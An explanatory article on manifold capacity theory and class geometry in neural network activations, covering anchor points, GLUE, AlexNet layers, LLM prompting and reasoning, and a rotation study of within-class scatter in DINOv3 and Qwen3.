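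The formula and the bounds also assume that the $m$ examples are independent. If five sentences come from one document and their deviations from the class mean have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as accurate as an average of 1.7 independent examples. The same problem arises with five photographs of one dog or five frames from one video.

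## How many classes a linear readout can separate

The few-shot formula predicts how often a typical new activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. *Manifold capacity* is stricter because it requires a flat boundary to put every activation of a class on the correct side. This capacity is the largest number of classes per dimension for which such a boundary usually exists when each class is randomly assigned to one of the two sides with equal probability.

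Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) developed the theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* to study how brains and artificial networks recognize objects. They call the set of all activations in a class a *manifold*, even if it does not form a smooth surface.

### From single points to whole classes

Suppose each class is a single point, as in complete neural collapse. Give each of $P$ points in $N$ dimensions a random label, plus or minus, and look for a flat boundary through the origin that separates the two labels. Unless the points line up in some special way, the number of labellings that work is

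$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

out of $2^P$. For four points in a plane, this is 8 out of 16. The fraction is always one half when $P=2N$, and in many dimensions it changes abruptly around that value. In 100 dimensions, a boundary exists for nearly every labelling of 150 points but for only about 0.1% of the labellings of 250 points. The capacity $\alpha=P/N$ of single points is therefore 2.

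At the other extreme, each class extends without limit in $D$ directions. The readout's weight vector then has to be perpendicular to all $D$ of them, since otherwise its score would change sign somewhere within the class. $P$ classes use up $PD$ dimensions in this way, which leaves $N-PD$ dimensions for separating $P$ points. Setting $P=2(N-PD)$ gives

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12},$$

or about 0.095 for $D=10$. Classes of finite size fall between these two extremes.

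### Anchor points

Close to capacity, few boundaries still work. The weight vector of the one with the widest margin is a weighted sum with at most one point from each class:

$$w=\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\tilde x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $y_i=\pm1$ is the label of class $i$. The point $\tilde x_i$ is the *anchor point* of the class. It is either one of the class's activations or a weighted average of several.

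A class's anchor point depends on the labels and positions of the other classes. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the class of vases, which has one anchor point when the boundary separates vases from cabbages and another when it separates them from birdhouses. Varying the other classes' labels and positions therefore produces a distribution of anchor points, which the effective radius and dimension describe.

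Let $\delta$ be the anchor point's deviation from the class centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. Then

$$R^2=\mathbb E\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,\qquad D=\mathbb E\left(t^\top\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)^2 .$$

The vector $t$ represents the combined influence of all the other classes on the boundary, and it has one standard Gaussian component for each direction in which the class varies. If the class is a ball, its anchor point lies directly opposite $t$, so $D=\mathbb E\lVert t\rVert^2$, the ball's ordinary dimension. If the class is a thin needle, its anchor point is nearly always at one end, so only the component of $t$ along the needle matters and $D$ is about 1.

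### Capacity from radius and dimension

Chung and colleagues show that a class with many effective dimensions has about the same capacity as a ball with the same $R$ and $D$. Separating balls is like separating their centres with some room to spare. The required margin is

$$\kappa=\frac{R\sqrt D}{\sqrt{1+R^2}},$$

and a formula that Elizabeth Gardner derived for single points gives the capacity at that margin:

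$$\frac1\alpha=\int_{-\infty}^{\kappa}\frac{e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\kappa-s)^2\,ds .$$

For large $\kappa$ the integral is close to $\kappa^2+1$. Dropping the 1 gives the approximation that most papers quote:

$$\alpha\approx\frac{1+1/R^2}{D}.$$

| Radius $R$ | Dimension $D$ | Quoted approximation | Gardner's integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1.24 |

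With a radius of 1, a readout from 1,000 dimensions could separate about 167 ten-dimensional classes but only about 38 fifty-dimensional ones. The approximation fails badly for small classes, and in the last row it gives a capacity above the maximum possible value of 2. It requires a large $R\sqrt D$ as well as a large $D$, although Chung and colleagues find that a $D$ of about 5 is enough in practice. It also assumes that the boundary needs no extra margin and that the centres and directions of scatter are random.

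### What variance and participation ratio miss

Suppose each class is an ellipsoid whose axes have radii $R_i$, again relative to the centre's distance from the origin. For ellipsoids with many axes, the formulas for the effective radius and dimension combine into

$$\kappa^2=\sum_i\frac{R_i^2}{1+R_i^2},\qquad \frac1\alpha\approx1+\kappa^2\quad\text{for large }\kappa.$$

Each direction of scatter therefore reduces the number of dimensions available to the readout by between zero and one. The reduction is 0.01 for an axis of radius 0.1, 0.5 for radius 1, and 0.99 for radius 10. Going from radius 1 to radius 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but only roughly doubles the reduction, because the readout can be perpendicular to a very long axis, which makes it insensitive to scatter along that axis.

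Chung and colleagues use an ellipsoid with ten long axes of radius $r$ and 190 short ones of radius $0.1r$. Their formulas give the following values as it grows without changing shape:

| $r$ | Participation ratio of the ellipsoid | Effective dimension $D$ | Effective radius $R$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 14 | 0.09 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 14 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 14 | 192 | 1.10 | 0.009 |

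The participation ratio stays the same because it doesn't depend on scale. At $r=10$, each short axis has radius 1 and uses up half a dimension, so the short axes use up 95 dimensions in total and the long ones about 10. The short axes hold only 16% of the variance, so someone who looked only at the largest principal components would miss most of what makes these classes hard to separate.

### Two roles of dimension

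Spreading the same total variance over 50 directions instead of 10 lowered the few-shot error from 19% to 2%, but it also lowered the capacity of balls of radius 1 from 0.167 to 0.038.

The difference arises because few-shot accuracy depends mainly on typical activations, whereas capacity depends on the extreme ones. Suppose the weight vector has a component of typical size $a$ along each of a ball's $D$ directions. A typical point on the ball's surface then shifts the readout's score by about $aR$, whatever $D$ is, but the most extreme point shifts it by $aR\sqrt D$. The extreme shift is about 3 times the typical one in 10 dimensions and about 7 times in 50 dimensions.

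The two theories also assume that the readout has different information. A few-shot classifier has to estimate the class means, and high dimension makes errors in those estimates less harmful. The capacity calculation has no such errors because it uses every activation to set the boundary. Whether a low-dimensional class is better therefore depends on the readout's task.

### From pixels to features in AlexNet

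Cohen and colleagues measured capacity through the layers of AlexNet, using 50 ImageNet classes at a time and the 10% of images in each class that the network scored highest. From the pixels to the last feature layer, the effective dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the quoted approximation, these changes raise capacity about sevenfold: the drop in dimension contributes a factor of 4 and the drop in radius a factor of 1.7. An untrained network with the same architecture improved very little.

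To check that radius and dimension were enough to explain the result, Cohen and colleagues replaced each class with a ball that matched it in both, and the capacity stayed nearly the same. When they let the dimension change but held the radius at its value in the pixels, the balls reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last layers.

The values for the pixels mostly reflect how many images Cohen and colleagues used. If each of the $P$ classes consists of $M$ unrelated random points, there are $MP$ points to separate, so the capacity is $2/M$. The theory gives such a class a radius of $\sqrt{\pi-1}\approx1.46$ and a dimension of about $0.73M$. The top 10% of an ImageNet class is roughly 100 images, which gives a dimension of about 73, close to the measured value. With all of the roughly 1,000 images, the dimension would be about 730. Cohen and colleagues therefore also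 report capacity as a multiple of $2/M$. This multiple is near 1 in the pixels and an order of magnitude higher in the last layers.

### When classes are aligned

The original theory assumes that the classes lie in random positions, but real classes often share directions. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, worked out the effect for spherical classes. If $\psi$ is the correlation between class centres and $\lambda$ is the correlation between their directions of scatter, capacity depends on the radius only through

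$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\psi}} .$$

With $R=1$ and $D=10$, a centre correlation of 0.75 has the same effect as doubling the radius and lowers the capacity from 0.167 to 0.11. Random labels put classes with similar centres on both sides, so what the centres share doesn't help to separate them. A correlation of 0.75 between the directions of scatter has the same effect as halving the radius and raises the capacity to 0.34. When classes scatter in the same directions, one weight vector can avoid those directions for all of them.

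The *GLUE* framework (geometry linked to untangling efficiency) measures such alignments directly. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, describe how it computes capacity from recorded activations:

1. Give every class a random label, $+1$ or $-1$, and multiply its activations by that label.
2. Draw a random vector $t$ with variance 1 in each of the $N$ dimensions.
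3. Project $t$ onto the cone of all sums of the multiplied activations with non-negative weights.
4. Average the squared length of the projection over many draws. This is the number of dimensions the readout needs, and dividing $P$ by it gives the capacity.

For $P$ perpendicular points, the projection keeps each of the $P$ relevant components of $t$ only when its sign matches the label. Each component contributes ½ on average, so the readout needs $P/2$ dimensions and the capacity is again 2.

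The point that each class contributes to the projection is its anchor point for that draw. GLUE takes the average anchor point as the centre of the class and measures the radius and dimension from the deviations around it. It adds three alignment measures, which are average absolute inner products between the centres of different classes, between their deviations, and between the centre of one class and the deviations of another. The GLUE centre isn't the class mean, because anchor points come disproportionately from the edge of a class that faces the boundary. (The simplified radius formula that Chou and colleagues print also lacks the square root in the 2017 definition, so a radius of 2 would appear as 4.)

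### Instructions and demonstrations

Capacity describes what an ideal readout could do with a model's activations, so comparing it with the model's accuracy can help locate an error. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, made this comparison for language models that sorted sentences into five emotions. Some prompts listed the categories in an instruction, and others contained *demonstrations*, which are example sentences with their labels. They computed capacity from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names a category.

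The instruction gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, but even a couple of demonstrations gave higher capacity than the instruction. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples the prompt contained, while capacity in the final layer barely changed. Random guessing would score 0.2, so the worst prompts made the model less accurate than chance, even though the emotions remained about as separable as with other prompts. When the demonstrations consistently used the wrong labels, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences, accuracy was low but capacity was close to its value with correct labels.

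Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that these failures arise mainly where the model converts its activations into words. Training a linear classifier on the same activations would test this more directly. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026) make that comparison for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but handles new ones only much later. They find that the activations improve gradually from the start, while the output layer adapts faster and fits the training examples before the activations are good enough to generalize.

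### Separability during step-by-step reasoning

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked separability while a model worked through a problem. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested logical expressions, each with 31 operations, and had it write out the result of every operation in a fixed order. The model got 99% of the final answers right this way (254 of 256), compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

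Researchers grouped activations from matching points in the text by whether a given operation's correct result was true or false, then computed how many random dimensions a readout needs to separate the two groups. Capacity here is 2 divided by that number. Because this capacity is computed with the real labels rather than random ones, it measures how easily a readout can make one particular distinction.

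For each operation, capacity peaked just before the model wrote the result, then returned to its earlier level. It rose again, though less, when the model used that result in a later operation. A trained linear probe could still recover the result long after the first peak. The two measures can diverge because a probe needs only one direction that distinguishes the results, even if it accounts for little of the variance, while capacity is high only if the results remain distinguishable after projection onto a few random dimensions.

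Chun and colleagues suggest that the model makes a result easy to separate when it uses that result, then frees the space for other results. The pattern also appeared in two other models and in a task about eligibility rules written in ordinary prose. However, some of the first peak is expected, because the next token there is the result itself and the activation has to distinguish "True" from "False". A stronger test of their explanation would be to remove the separability at the later peak and check whether the next operation fails.

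### Predicting failures on new classes

High capacity on the training classes needn't mean that a network's activations will be useful for other classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks of five architectures on datasets such as CIFAR-10, varying the depth, optimizer, learning rate and weight decay. They then trained linear classifiers on the networks' activations for new classes, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes could differ markedly in accuracy on the new ones.

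Measures computed only from the original classes predicted these differences. Networks did worse on new classes when the original ones had a lower effective dimension or a lower *utility*, a factor $\Psi$ between 0 and 1 in a version of the capacity relation:

$$\alpha=\frac{\Psi\,(1+1/R^2)}{D}.$$

Halving both $D$ and $\Psi$ leaves the capacity unchanged, although both changes are warning signs. Capacity alone could therefore miss the problem.

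Chou and colleagues also examined 20 ImageNet architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy, but where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they did better on new classes. This result is useful for choosing between networks, though it is a correlation, and the two sets of weights come from different training recipes.

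The 2025 study of feature learning seems to show the opposite, but it measured the dimension of the new classes, not the training classes. When training on CIFAR-10 changed a ResNet-18's features too strongly, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell and the effective dimension of the CIFAR-100 classes rose. A high dimension in the new classes makes them harder for a linear readout to separate. A low dimension in the training classes may instead indicate that the network has discarded variation that the new classes need, much as Hui and colleagues argued about neural collapse.

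### Random groupings and finite samples

A network rarely has to separate random groups of classes. Five classes can be divided between two sides in 16 ways, and only five of these set one class apart from the rest, as a classifier that names a single category must do. With 50 classes, a random labeling almost never sets one class apart. Chung and colleagues show that capacity can be much higher when only a small fraction $f$ of the classes is on one side, provided $fR^2$ is small. Classes that form natural clusters can also have low capacity for random groupings even when the groupings that matter, such as animals versus vehicles, are very easy to separate.

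Estimates of a mean or covariance settle down as the sample grows, but measured capacity can keep falling. Adding an activation to a class never makes the class easier to separate, and a single outlier or mislabelled example may become an anchor point. Gaussian clouds have no outer edge, so their measured capacity falls slowly towards $1/(D+\tfrac12)$ as samples are added. Comparisons are therefore fair only with equal numbers of samples, as in the reasoning experiment, where every measurement used the same expressions. For 256 activations with unrelated labels, the capacity in that experiment would be about 0.016, but this baseline depends on the sample size.

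Capacity estimates also depend on how researchers handle correlations. Before computing capacity, Cohen and colleagues remove the directions that the class centres share. Wakhloo and colleagues found that this method substantially overestimates capacity in the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained without labels, while their own estimate matched direct simulation. Chung co-authored all the capacity studies described here, so tests by unrelated groups would make the findings about language models and new classes more secure.

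## Rotating the scatter while holding class means fixed

Manifold capacity theory began with classes that scatter in random directions and added correlations later. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) tested how much the direction of the scatter matters when a classifier must choose among hundreds of classes. They took activations from trained networks, rotated each class's deviations from its mean into random directions, and classified the altered activations using the class means.

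### Radius and variance along a centroid

The procedure first rescales every coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, which puts the global mean at the origin. Each class $j$ then gets a unit vector $u_j=\mu_j/\lVert\mu_j\rVert$ that points from the origin toward its mean. An activation $h$ gets the score $u_j^\top h$ for each class and is assigned to the class with the highest score. Avidan and colleagues call this *prototype classification*. If all class means had the same length, this would be the nearest-class-mean rule.

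Two quantities describe the scatter of a class $k$:

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_k)}{\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{u_j^\top\Sigma_k u_j}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_k)} .$$

The radius $R$ is the typical size of a deviation divided by the distance of the class mean from the origin. The share $\sigma_j^2$ is the fraction of class $k$'s variance that lies along the mean of class $j$, where $j$ may equal $k$. In the two-class example from the first section, centring puts the means at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so $R=\sqrt8\approx2.8$ and the share along either mean is $4/8$. In $N$ dimensions, a random direction accounts for $1/N$ of the variance on average.

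### What random deviations would predict

As a baseline, Avidan and colleagues work out the accuracy when nothing is aligned with anything else. Each coordinate of each class mean is an independent standard Gaussian number, and each coordinate of a deviation is Gaussian with variance $R^2$. The means then have length close to $\sqrt N$, so an activation's score for its own class is about $\sqrt N+Rz$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Its score for any other class has mean 0 and variance $1+R^2$. The 1 comes from chance overlap between the two means and the $R^2$ from the deviation. With $P$ classes, the own score has to beat $P-1$ others:

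$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb E_z\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N+Rz}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right)^{P-1}\right],$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$.

Avidan and colleagues' main example has $N=4096$ and $P=1000$, so the own score averages 64. At a radius of 4, the best of the 999 other scores is typically around 13, and errors practically never happen. Accuracy starts to fall when the radius $R$ becomes comparable to $\sqrt{N/\ln P}$, which they put at around 20. By the formula, accuracy is still 99.8% at a radius of 10, then drops to 83% at 15 and 48% at 20.

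### Classes of equal radius and unequal accuracy

The activations in this example come from the largest DINOv3 model, an image network with 6.7 billion parameters. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2025) trained it without labels, although a tenth of its training used ImageNet images. Avidan and colleagues classified the images in all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

The class radii ranged from 0.4 to 4.3, far below 20, so the baseline predicts essentially no errors. But the measured accuracy was 85.5%, falling from near 100% for the most compact classes to about 61% for the widest.

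Radius explains only part of the differences in accuracy between classes. Among the 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy averaged 90.4% but ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%, so something other than the amount of scatter must make some of these classes much harder than others.

### The rotation

To find out whether that something is the direction of the scatter, Avidan and colleagues altered each class as follows:

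1. Subtract the class mean $\mu_k$ from every activation in the class, which leaves the deviations $\delta$.
2. Draw one random rotation $O_k$ for the class, and apply it to all of its deviations.
3. Add the mean back, so that each activation becomes $\mu_k+O_k\delta$.
4. Classify the new activations with the same class means as before.

The rotated deviations still average to zero, so every class mean stays where it was. Their lengths don't change, so every radius stays the same. The rotation also preserves the distances between members of a class and the eigenvalues of each within-class covariance. CDNV and the participation ratio of each class therefore stay the same, but directional CDNV can change.

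Rotating the scatter raised accuracy from 85.5% to 100% because it removed most of the variance along the class means. In a typical DINOv3 class, about 6% of the variance lies along the class's own mean and 1.4% along the mean of its strongest rival, compared with 0.024% along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. At the average radius of 1.5, the rotation reduces the typical deviation along the rival's mean from 0.18 to 0.02 times the length of the class's own mean.

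The result depends on having many dimensions. In the two-class example, a random rotation would leave the average variance along the line between the means at 4. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation is almost certain to remove the errors at these radii, so the 100% is not surprising. The informative finding is that the original deviations lie much more along the class means than they would by chance.

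The rotation doesn't distinguish between two possible explanations for this. Deviations might point specifically towards certain other classes, or deviations and means might all be concentrated in the same few directions of a large space. Rotating the deviations only within the space spanned by the class means would help separate the two explanations.

Avidan and colleagues also applied another random rotation to each whole class, including its mean, which changes the angles between class means. Accuracy showed almost no further change, and they infer that those angles play a minor role in it. But they tried this only after randomizing the deviations. When the scatter along the means is already tiny, it matters little whether two means are 60 or 90 degrees apart, but it could matter a good deal with the original scatter.

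### Inflating the scatter

Another manipulation keeps the direction of every deviation and changes its size. Avidan and colleagues replaced each activation with

$$\mu_k+\frac{R^\star}{R}\,\delta,$$

which gives every class the same radius $R^\star$, and then made $R^\star$ larger and larger. Eventually the class mean contributes almost nothing to the activation, and only the direction of the deviation can reveal the class. If deviations were random, accuracy would fall to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Instead it levelled off at 39.2%.

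The deviations therefore carry information about the class even without the mean. In 93% of the classes, they vary more along their own class's mean than along any other class's mean. One way to picture this is that some images show their category more strongly than others, and their activations lie further out along the same line. Those activations keep the right label however much the deviations grow.

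If a deviation $\delta$ gives its own class the highest score, then $-\delta$ gives that class the lowest. When both are equally common, accuracy at infinite radius can't exceed 50%, so the 39% should be compared with that limit, which doesn't apply at smaller radii. After the rotation, inflating the scatter gave accuracies close to those from the baseline formula at every radius, including a fall to chance.

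Avidan and colleagues list these results for 12 networks, including audio and language models, and DINOv3 is the most extreme. Accuracy for the others levelled off between 6% and 31%, still well above chance. Rotation raised accuracy to at least 99.9% in all 12.

### A few rivals for each class

The scatter of a class is oriented mainly towards a few other means. Avidan and colleagues rank the other classes by $\sigma_j$ and call the top-ranked ones its *rivals*. For leopards in DINOv3, the first three are snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. When the classifier could choose only between the true class and its top 6 rivals, its accuracy was within 3% of its accuracy with all 1,000 classes. With 37 rivals, it was within 1%. For a typical class, the same rival was the strongest competitor for more than half of the images.

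Some rivals are objects that appear in the same photographs. King crabs have "plate" among their top five rivals, and flutes have "stage". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of ImageNet's labels, points out that many of its images show objects from several classes. If a photograph of a crab on a plate has the single label "king crab", answering "plate" counts as an error. Part of the alignment with rivals may therefore accurately reflect what the images contain.

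### Predicting accuracy from the rivals

The theory built on these rivals predicts the accuracy of each class. Dividing all scores by $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ gives

$$t_k=1+R\sigma_k s_k,\qquad t_j=g_j+R\sigma_j s_j .$$

Here $g_j$ is the cosine between the means of the class and its rival, and $s_k$ and $s_j$ are the deviation's components along the two means, rescaled to variance 1. If they are Gaussian with correlation $\rho_j$, the probability of losing to one particular rival is

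$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1-g_j}{R\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho_j\sigma_k\sigma_j}}\right).$$

The numerator is the gap between the average scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. For DINOv3, the average values are $R=1.5$ and $\sigma_k=0.24$, with $\sigma_j=0.12$, $g_j=0.29$ and $\rho_j=0.04$ for the strongest rival. With these values, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations and the error is 3.6%. After a random rotation, the same gap is about 25 standard deviations.

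For several rivals, the theory assumes that their scores are independent once the own score is known. The accuracy is then a product over rivals, averaged over the own score's fluctuation $z$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb E_z\prod_j\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\sigma_k-\rho_j\sigma_j)\,z+(1-g_j)/R}{\sigma_j\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}}\right).$$

With 20 rivals per class, the predicted accuracy is generally too high. Averaged over 36 networks, it is 73.4%, while the measured accuracy is 67.2%. Avidan and colleagues attribute the excess to extreme deviations, which are more common than in a Gaussian and cause many of the errors. They compensate by multiplying all the radii in a network by the same factor, 1.32 for DINOv3. The predicted and measured accuracies of DINOv3's classes then correlate at 0.95.

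That number was fitted to the measured accuracies, so the match in average accuracy is partly built in. The correlation across classes is better evidence, because one number per network can't adjust classes individually. Still, the theory uses 62 measured quantities for each class, taken from the same activations it describes. It shows which features of the scatter are enough to account for the errors, but it doesn't predict accuracy from a few examples.

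The theory also complicates one of the paper's suggestions, to train networks so that each class scatters strongly along its own mean. Scatter along a class's own mean causes errors too. In the one-rival example, halving $\sigma_k$ to 0.12 would cut the error from 3.6% to 0.2%. Encouraging this scatter should therefore help only if it draws enough variance away from the rivals.

### Rival words in a language model

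For language models, the classes are words to predict. Avidan and colleagues selected 320 common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from TinyStories, with forms such as "say" and "said" in one class. Each activation comes from the token just before the word. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, prototype classification identified the next word 56.6% of the time. The rival classes for "forest" include "park", "garden" and "grass", and those for "happy" include "proud" and "glad".

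Rotation also brought accuracy to 100% in language models, but this can't mean that the network could have predicted every word. The rotation uses the true label to choose which mean to keep and which $O_k$ to apply, which adds information that the original activations don't contain. It therefore separates even identical activations that precede "forest" in one story and "park" in another.

Scatter should also align with rival classes when a good model is uncertain. An activation that supports both "forest" and "park" should deviate from the mean for "forest" towards the mean for "park". Removing this scatter would remove the model's uncertainty along with the errors.

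### Larger models and total scatter

The same measurements across model sizes show that better classification doesn't require less total scatter. The fourth column below is the average radius times the average $\sigma_j$ of the strongest rival, a rough estimate of the size of the deviations along that rival's mean.

| Model | Accuracy | Average radius | Scatter along strongest rival's mean | Cosine with rival's mean |
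|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 21 million parameters | 70.6% | 1.68 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| DINOv3, 840 million | 85.5% | 1.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion | 85.5% | 1.50 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 40.6% | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 54.0% | 2.12 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 56.6% | 2.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

In Qwen3, the radius grew slightly with model size while accuracy rose by 16 percentage points. The scatter along the mean of the strongest rival class fell, and the angle between the two class means grew. This fits Luthra and colleagues' finding that self-supervised image networks can keep much of their total scatter while directional CDNV collapses.

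Avidan and colleagues conclude that reduced variability can't be what makes larger models better. This is well supported for Qwen3, but less total scatter may well have contributed to the improvement in DINOv3. There, the radius fell steadily over the first five sizes as accuracy rose. Only the largest model broke the pattern, and it was no more accurate than the one before it. The DINOv3 sizes also aren't independent cases, since Siméoni and colleagues distilled the smaller models from the largest one.

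### Stored activations and trained classifiers

The paper describes its evidence as causal, but the rotation establishes only what causes errors in one classification rule, applied to activations that had already been recorded. The researchers did not feed the rotated activations into any network.

Putting the rotated activations back into a running model would raise a further problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Such a change is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can trigger computations that never occur on ordinary inputs. A random rotation moves deviations into directions in which the class may hardly vary, so any resulting change in the model's output would be hard to interpret. Shrinking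 only the components along a few rival means would change the activations much less.

Accuracy also depends on the classifier. Avidan and colleagues compared their rule with a linear classifier trained on 90% of the activations and tested on the rest. The linear classifier was more accurate by 3 percentage points for the largest DINOv3 and by about 5 on average for image networks. Siméoni and colleagues report 88.4% for their own linear classifier on ImageNet's validation images, so class means alone come close to that accuracy.

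Class means are a poorer substitute for a trained classifier in models such as BERT, which fill in a masked word using the text on both sides. In these models, the trained classifier scored 12 points higher on average than the prototype rule. The two methods also agreed much less about which words were hard, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.87 for image networks. Like the Fisher direction, a trained classifier can avoid some of the scatter that causes errors under the prototype rule.

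The language results also come from whichever layer gave the prototype rule its highest accuracy. In Qwen3-32B, that was three layers before the end, and accuracy at the final layer was 47.0%. The work is a preprint from August 2026, and one group analyzed all 36 networks. Lee and Sompolinsky also developed manifold capacity theory with Chung, so researchers outside this line of work have yet to run the rotation test.
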